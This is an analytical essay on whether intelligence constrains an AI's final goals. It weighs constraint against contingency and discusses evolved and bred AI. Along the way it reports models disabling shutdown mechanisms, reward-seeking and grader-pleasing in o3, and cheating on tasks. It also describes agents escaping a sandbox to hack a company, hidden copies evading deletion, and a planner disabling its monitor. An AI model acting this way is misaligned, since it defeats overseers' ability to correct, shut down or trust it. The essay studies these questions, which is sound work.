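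Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's model o3. A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of o3 on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

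A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, company leaders or graders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

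In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The increase seen in o3 did not appear, so this kind of training does not always produce it. The effect may depend on how much training a model gets, how varied the tasks are, or what the model was like beforehand.

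If the contingency reading is right, a different selection process should favour different ends, and these results fit that prediction. Natural selection favoured hunger and fear, while o3's training seems to have favoured attention to graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

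AI systems are also a filtered sample of possible minds. Their developers kept the ones that did well in training, so a goal that never appears among them may be hard to train for rather than impossible. If training always rewarded systems that kept themselves running, every capable AI system might acquire self-maintenance as a final goal. As with evolved animals, this would not show that intelligence requires that goal.

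### Text written by evolved minds

Natural selection also influences language models indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. People fear death, want status and love their children, and they often write about these things. They have written many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A language model that seems to value its own survival could have learned to do so from any of this writing.

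Language models learn from human beings, so survival-seeking in a language model is weak evidence for constraint. Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model resists being switched off. If constraint and contingency start out equally likely, and the probability of this result is 90% under constraint and 70% under contingency, the probability of constraint rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If the model had learned nothing from human beings, the probability of the result under contingency might be 30%, since the model could still protect itself as a means to other goals. The probability of constraint would then rise to 75%.

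The absence of an animal's goals in a model is more informative. If a model is trained on a great deal of writing about hunger, jealousy and the fear of death but pursues none of the corresponding goals, it has its abilities without those goals, even though it had many chances to acquire them. A defender of constraint can reply that the model's intelligence derives from people, whose thinking did depend on such goals. This reply does not apply to systems like DreamerV3, which learn from their own experience, but those systems are so far much less general than models trained on human writing.

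Later reinforcement learning may not remove the influence of the training text, because it has to start with the behaviour that the text made available. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect what happens during it, including a tendency for common dispositions to become more common. A disposition that is already common appears more often in training, so it has more chances to earn reward. Soubki and colleagues' result concerns the extreme case, in which a trait appears in none of the model's answers and so has no chance to earn reward.

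### Why a model might resist being switched off

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models simple problems to solve and let them discover that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere, and in some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models they tested stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

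Such resistance has three possible explanations. The model may value its continued operation as a final goal, as the middle form requires. It may keep itself running to finish the problems. Or it may be imitating what people and fictional machines do in similar situations. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result suggests that some of the models were trying to finish a task whose instructions conflicted. But it does not rule out a weak final goal of staying in operation, which a clear order could override.

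Højmark and colleagues' method could help to separate these explanations. Their documents described what graders reward but never how AI systems behave, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour the researchers were testing for. Researchers could likewise train two copies of one model on invented documents about what follows a shutdown. One copy would read that a replacement system finishes interrupted work equally well, and the other that interrupted work is lost. Neither set of documents would describe how AI systems react to a shutdown, and both would say that graders ignore these reactions, so seeking approval could not explain a difference between the copies.

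The researchers would then give both copies ordinary work and an opportunity to delay a shutdown. If the model resists as a means of finishing the work, resistance should be common only when a shutdown would destroy the work. If continued operation is a final goal, the model should resist even when the work would survive. To detect imitation, the researchers would present the shutdown as a dramatic scene like those in science fiction in some runs and as a dull maintenance notice in others. They could also repeat the experiment on a model trained without any writing about survival, although removing all such writing from human text would be extremely difficult.

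| Change to the experiment | If survival is a final goal | If survival is a means | If resistance is imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement will finish the work equally well | Resistance continues | Resistance mostly stops | Little change |
| A maintenance notice replaces the dramatic scene | Resistance continues | Resistance continues if the work is at risk | Resistance falls |
| The training text contains nothing about survival | Resistance continues if the goal has another source | Resistance continues if the work is at risk | Resistance disappears |

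A final goal can also begin as imitation. A model might learn from human writing to value its own survival, and then protect itself skilfully in situations unlike any it has read about. It would behave as the first two rows predict for a final goal, but an equally capable model trained on the filtered text would not resist. In that case, the goal would be real, but intelligence would not require it.

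The experimenters would also have to decide what counts as survival for a system they can copy. A model might be indifferent to the end of one conversation but try to prevent the deletion of its weights, or it might accept that deletion if a successor had the same goals. The experimenters would need to test each of these possibilities separately.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap. Partly for this reason, they taught the preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt. A model could also have survival as a final goal but not act on it because it cares more about following orders. The experiment should therefore include choices in which survival requires no sacrifice and nobody has given an order, such as two equally good ways to finish a job,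 only one of which ends with the model's deletion. A model that values its own survival at all should prefer the way that avoids deletion. If a highly capable model reliably showed no preference, and recognition of the test could not explain this, the middle form would be very hard to defend.

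## What each reading implies for possible and for likely goals

An AI indifferent to its own deletion would be strong evidence against the middle form of constraint, but it would not establish the orthogonality thesis. The implications for the thesis depend on which reading is right, and on whether we ask about the final goals an intelligent system could have or the ones it probably will have.

### Goals that each reading leaves possible

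The weak form of constraint is compatible with the possibility version, because counting sand and making paperclips are both final goals. The middle form rules out a pure paperclip maker, but not one that also values survival for its own sake. How differently the two would behave depends on how much an intelligent agent must care about surviving, which the middle form does not specify. Suppose an agent could melt down its body for enough steel to make 10,000 paperclips. It will keep its body if it values its survival as highly as 20,000 paperclips, but if it values its survival only as highly as 50, it will melt itself down, as a pure paperclip maker would.

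The strong form refutes the possibility version, because it requires every intelligent mind to have a whole set of goals like those of living things. The contingency reading only removes the objection that every intelligent animal has drives, so the possibility version still needs its own argument.

### Armstrong's argument that such minds can exist

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use.

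Armstrong starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that gets as much reward as possible. AIXI works with any reward signal, so in theory the best possible agent could have any measurable goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent that wants paperclips and sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make them. Although this designer could not exist, such a machine is possible if the designer would succeed.

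This step is weaker than it looks because Heylighen's relevance argument is about minds that cannot examine every possibility, and AIXI can. A supporter of constraint could also reply that the imaginary designer would find that every workable machine needs a drive to maintain itself, which the thought experiment rules out by assumption.

Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no training or evolutionary pressure could give an efficient agent. They must believe that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong reason to build an agent with that goal would fail. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal efficiently itself, even though a rich enough state could surely pay most of its citizens to make paperclips, for example. Armstrong thinks such an inability would contradict everything we know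 about human nature.

A supporter of the strong form could accept this example, because the citizens of that state would still want food, safety and company. It shows that minds with animal goals can together serve a strange purpose, but not that a mind can lack those goals. Even if no mind can lack them, such a state could still harm a neighbouring country, for example by dismantling it for its iron.

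Armstrong describes a similar design for a single AI. One part is a capable planner that values its own preservation above everything else. Another part measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the planner if progress stops, so the planner works hard for that goal in order to survive. Because the design relies on the planner's wish to survive, it would work even if the middle form were true and every intelligent agent had that wish. Designers could then use the wish to make such an agent serve almost any other goal. The main weakness is that a planner much cleverer than the part that monitors it would try to disable that part.

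Armstrong's argument about machines more intelligent than people relies on oracles, systems that accurately answer questions about the world. An ordinary AI with the goal of making paperclips could ask an oracle what would follow from each of its options and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together, the AI and the oracle would make paperclips with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies that this is possible would have to hold that nobody can build an oracle, or that an oracle could predict everything except what would produce paperclips.

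These arguments are stronger against some forms of constraint than others. Armstrong distinguishes convergence, the claim that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals, from incompleteness, the claim that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who foresaw it would try to prevent it, but accepts that his case against incompleteness is weaker. The strong form of constraint resembles convergence, but the middle form is a kind of incompleteness, so Armstrong's arguments are weaker against it. Better evidence against the middle form comes from systems such as DreamerV3, which learned many tasks in which nothing could injure or kill it.

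### Agents with a reason to change their own goals

An intelligent agent may not keep a goal, even if it can have it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish strong from weak orthogonality (these terms are unrelated to strong and weak constraint). Strong orthogonality holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in every environment. Weak orthogonality holds only that each such combination is possible in some environment, which is close to the possibility version.

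Their case against strong orthogonality is that an agent may serve its original goal better by changing it when others wouldn't trust its promises. Suppose a paperclip maker could produce 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, but its programmers can inspect its goals and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off. Its expected output is then 100 tonnes. Promising to look after the programmers would not help, because they know that a pure paperclip maker would break the promise as soon as it was safe. If it rewrites its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, they may let it run, and it might make 500 tonnes, so the change serves its original goal.

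This works only if it matters to the paperclip maker how other agents treat it, and if those agents can at least partly observe its goals. Three of the four teams that investigated Samuel Marks's model discovered its hidden objective, so such inspection is realistic, though not reliable.

Miller and colleagues expect competition to affect how much of its original goal an agent keeps. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to win anyone's trust and can keep its goal. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably change its goal somewhat. If many equally matched AIs compete so fiercely that a slight disadvantage is fatal, each has to give up more and more of its original goal, until the survivors all have nearly the same goals, suited to survival. These agents would value survival because of their circumstances. An equally intelligent agent with no rivals would not have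 to, so Miller and colleagues challenge strong orthogonality but leave the possibility version intact.

### Goals that capable systems will probably have

The likelihood version concerns the systems people will actually build, and Armstrong does not try to settle it. He notes that a particular team will build the first advanced AIs with particular methods and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

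The weak form of constraint adds only that a capable system will have some final goal. The middle form would make the likelihood version partly false, because an inspector who knew only that a system was highly capable could infer that it valued its own survival. This is not reassuring, because a system with survival as a final goal would have a reason to resist shutdown even when resisting did nothing for its other goals. Designers would have to give it a stronger reason to accept shutdown.

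If the strong form is true, the likelihood version is false. Capable AIs would want many of the things animals want. This would make them easier to predict but not necessarily safer to live with, since chimpanzees have familiar goals and still kill members of neighbouring groups.

On the contingency reading, a mind's goals depend on the process that built it, so an AI's goals depend on what its training and deployment select for. A system's intelligence can still be evidence about its goals, because a process can narrow the range of goals as much as a constraint can. Suppose developers know ten training methods, only one of them produces highly capable planners, and 90% of those planners want their graders' approval. An inspector who learned that a system was highly capable could be 90% sure that it wanted approval. Intelligence would not require this goal, and an eleventh method might produce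 equally capable planners without it.

| Reading | Possibility version | Likelihood version |
|---|---|---|
| Weak constraint | Unaffected | Almost unaffected, since a capable system must have some goal but it could be any |
| Middle constraint | False for goal sets without self-maintenance, but otherwise unaffected | False about survival, which every capable system would value, but open about other goals |
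| Strong constraint | False | False, because capable systems would share many ends with animals |
| Contingency | Safe from the objection that all intelligent animals have drives, but needs a separate argument that such minds can exist | Open, because it depends on what training and deployment select for |

Arguments about AI risk sometimes slip from possibility to likelihood. For example, Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. He means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all goals are about equally probable. That reader may then treat an AI's goal as a random choice from all possible goals, very few of which leave room for human beings, and conclude that the AI will almost certainly be hostile.

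Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, so we learn little about which goals are likely by counting the possible ones. A printing press can print almost any string of letters, and nearly all such strings are gibberish, but most books make sense because authors choose the letters. This comparison does not show that AI's goals will be good, since developers cannot yet reliably read a trained system's goals as an author can read a finished page. To judge which goals are likely, we need to know what developers aim for, how often they miss, and whether they tend to miss in the same direction.

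### Goals that change as an agent learns

Another objection is that goals and knowledge are not separate enough to vary independently. Jessica Taylor calls her version the obliqueness thesis because she sees them as axes that are neither parallel nor at right angles. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, Taylor holds that an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. Some values depend on the concepts the agent uses to describe the world, and those concepts change as it learns.

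Learning a fact can rule out a goal without fully determining what replaces it. A child who wants to please Father Christmas, for example, cannot keep exactly that goal after learning that he does not exist. The child may decide to please the parents who bought the presents, or may find that only the presents mattered. A paperclip maker might have a similar problem if better physics or engineering made it unclear what counts as a paperclip.

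If Taylor is right, a system's original goal imperfectly predicts what it will pursue once it is more intelligent. This weakens the likelihood version, since some goals would survive learning better than others. It weakens the possibility version less, because an agent that already understands the world very well could have a goal in terms of its final concepts. Some ordinary concepts also survive learning, since people who understand metallurgy still know what a paperclip is.

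The April essay goes further. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality, but denies that such an agent is a likely result when AIs improve themselves and compete. Keeping a narrow goal puts an agent at a disadvantage, because it must preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding changes, refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power and intelligence directly. Agents that value intelligence for its own sake should therefore tend to win.

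The philosopher Nick Land thinks selection turns agents towards instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and becoming more intelligent. In his view, what begins as a means becomes an end, and intelligence is the means that improves all the others. He therefore expects advanced minds to converge on wanting more intelligence, which would not necessarily make them kind.

Even a small burden could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose a paperclip maker's resources grow by a factor 1% smaller in each round than those of a rival that values intelligence. The ratio of its resources to the rival's would halve about every 69 rounds, as with the birds that had 1% fewer young because of an unused planning ability.

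But the burden might be much smaller than that, or might disappear. A paperclip maker can spend centuries doing research and building power stations while rarely consulting its definition of a paperclip. An agent that values intelligence also has to interpret its goal, because it must decide what counts as becoming more intelligent when its understanding of minds changes. That is not obviously easier than recognising a paperclip.

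*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* answers that an agent's motives have to last through repeated reflection and unforeseen changes, not just support useful research for a while. It also argues that even if an AI with a simple goal won early and eliminated all competition, it would still need to become more intelligent to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for unknown threats. That may be true, but it gives the winner a reason to value intelligence only as a means. No competition would remain to replace it with an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake.

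A commenter on the essay doubts that competition favours intelligence. Ants are very successful because they are well suited to their surroundings. Software copies itself far more easily than an ant does, so huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The reply is that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that people could change ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This reply works better against the ant example than against the objection itself, because the programs could adapt much faster than ants.

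The essay's evidence from human beings is also mixed. People inherited drives for food, status and exploration, and went on to build rockets and study abstract mathematics, which suggests that intelligence can broaden old drives. But the people who do these things still want affection and good food, and few want intelligence above all else. The ways people express their goals have changed more than the goals have converged.

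The essay states that its prediction would be wrong if models kept their literal training goals through large changes in how they understand the world, or if, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. The contingency reading is compatible with either result, and also with the essay's prediction, because it does not specify which ends a new kind of selection will favour.

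### Domesticated and wild selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already subject to natural selection and that this will make them selfish. If he is right, the process that gave animals their drives is also acting on AI systems, so people who accept the contingency reading should not share LeCun and Zador's confidence that AI will lack a survival instinct.

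Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems differ, companies keep and copy some and drop others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to deceive, seek power and have few moral scruples.

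The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But so does dog breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Selection reliably produces selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which animals reproduce. When a breeder chooses, the result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers both kinds of selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for the blind kind.

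AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways. Engineers copy ideas from competitors, so a new system can have many unrelated ancestors, and they sometimes redesign a system completely instead of changing it a little at a time. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people still decide which systems to build, release and abandon. They call this domestication, and say an AI would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that such an AI could become very dangerous.

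Domestication does not guarantee safety. An army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich argue that such a system's aggression would come from what the army wanted rather than from a struggle for survival.

Hendrycks's supporters can answer that competition forces companies to take risks that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But customers cannot see what an AI wants in the way they can see that an aeroplane has crashed. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to understand and regulate than aircraft. They compare its developers with early plant breeders, whose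 ignorance of genes made accidents such as poisonous potatoes more likely but did not give the plants a drive to dominate.

A more difficult objection is that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people who select it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is close to circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to hide it for its own benefit. Their reply works well against deliberate concealment, but selection can also favour deception in a system that has no plan to deceive. Soubki and colleagues' work on training shows that any trait that goes along with earning reward can spread. If graders miss some false answers, training will reward those answers, and the model may become better at producing them. This gives the model a tendency to satisfy graders, as o3's training seems to have done, but not a drive to survive. Domestication can therefore produce systems that deceive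 their breeders without having anything like an animal's motives.

### Breeders, ecosystems and imperfect control

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, posted on The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They write that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even among very simple systems. Tierra, for example, was a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it, although nobody had selected for them.

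This distinction is nearly the same as the one between domestication and going feral, but the three researchers are less confident that breeding will stay safe. Breeders selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, which don't help an organism escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it do so. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers also warn that a system need not be as intelligent as a person to cause serious harm. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

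They also argue that any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour those that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running, ten of them hard to detect, and each makes one more copy a day. Every day, security software deletes 90% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones. The number of ordinary copies falls to a fifth each day (2 × 0.1 = 0.2), while the number of hidden ones grows by 80% (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). After six days, about 64 ordinary copies and 340 hidden ones remain. The software will have deleted more than 99.9% of the copies, but most of those left are hard to detect and their number is growing.

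The example also shows that control does not have to be perfect. If the software deleted 60% of the hidden copies each day, their number would fall by a fifth daily (2 × 0.4 = 0.8) and they would probably die out. Defenders have to keep every variant from growing in number before a better-hidden one appears.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers the paper in detail, and *PNAS* published a shorter version in July. He agrees that people should not release self-replicating AI, but denies that current methods are close to producing an ecosystem. The paper's main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce successors. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that measure success, so people are still selecting which versions reproduce, as breeders do.

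The paper also argues that nobody controls the copying of openly available models, which hobbyists, companies and criminals can all adapt for their own purposes. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many kinds of dog. Different breeders want different things, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish motives. Some people will breed AI to deceive or attack, but that AI will still serve its breeders' purposes.

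He also doubts that greater cognitive ability makes systems harder to control. After decades of improvement, chess programs play far better than any human without resisting anyone. But they are a poor test of this because chess doesn't reward understanding people or getting around restrictions, both of which a general agent can learn to do.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because they won't understand the internal workings. Behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which the systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could allow evolution to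 begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation now, before scientists are certain.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance. He also considers the appeal to precaution one-sided, because restrictions can do harm too. His main disagreement is that animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while AI systems have narrow, temporary goals that people set. He writes that a language model would wait forever without a request. Nothing about its future depends on whether it deceives a user, whereas a moth's deceptive wing pattern helps its genes spread.

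That described chatbots better than it describes agents. One of Boudry's commenters notes that AI agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods. Another points to an incident in which agents using OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that people can control which models get copied without controlling everything those models do. It does not show that the agents wanted to survive, and no long process of blind selection preceded it. Boudry and Friederich set aside instrumental convergence, which may explain such behaviour better than evolution does.

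Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, agrees with Boudry that today's leading language models have no lasting final goal, and writes that they contain users' goals as a river contains water. These models are still consistent with weak constraint, because a model has a goal while it works on a user's request, and weak constraint does not require the goal to last. If they had no final goals at all, they would be counterexamples even to weak constraint.

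Estep also thinks AI could gain power without any drive to do so. Companies already protect their models from attack, improve them, and obtain money, energy and computing power for them. They do this for their own reasons, but it gives the models most of what Bostrom expected an AI to seek for itself. Wheat has similarly spread across much of the world because people plant and protect it. If AI takes over decisions in this way, we would learn less about the danger from its final goals than from what its owners want.

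### What each side expects to observe

If Hendrycks is right, the AI systems that companies adopt will become more autonomous, more deceptive and more inclined to seek power as competition increases. Boudry expects developers to retrain or drop systems that behave badly, so successive models should do better on alignment tests, as he believes they have. He also expects apparent deception to occur mostly in situations that encourage it, such as when a prompt resembles a story about a rogue AI. If some AI does go feral, he predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

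The evidence so far does not fit either prediction perfectly. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests improvement has not been steady. But cheating on a task is not a drive to survive, and the next versions may cheat less. A fairer test would compare successive models on problems their developers have never seen, because developers who select for good scores on known tests may get models that behave well mainly on those tests.

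Müller and colleagues would expect control to weaken as developers select for greater ability, and escaped systems to become harder to remove with each attempt. Finding one unauthorised copy would not confirm this, since a copy that never varies cannot evolve. For deception to count as Darwinian, Boudry requires that deceptive systems pass on the trait and outcompete honest ones over many generations. Investigators could look for this by tracing the descent of escaped copies and checking whether later ones were better at avoiding detection.

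Such observations are useful to regulators only if someone decides in advance what counts as too much. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make this criticism of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, and propose that safety assessments measure an AI deployment's capacity to evolve. A company might, for example, have to report whether its agents can start new copies of themselves, whether the copies inherit changes, and how many generations can pass before a person must approve the next.
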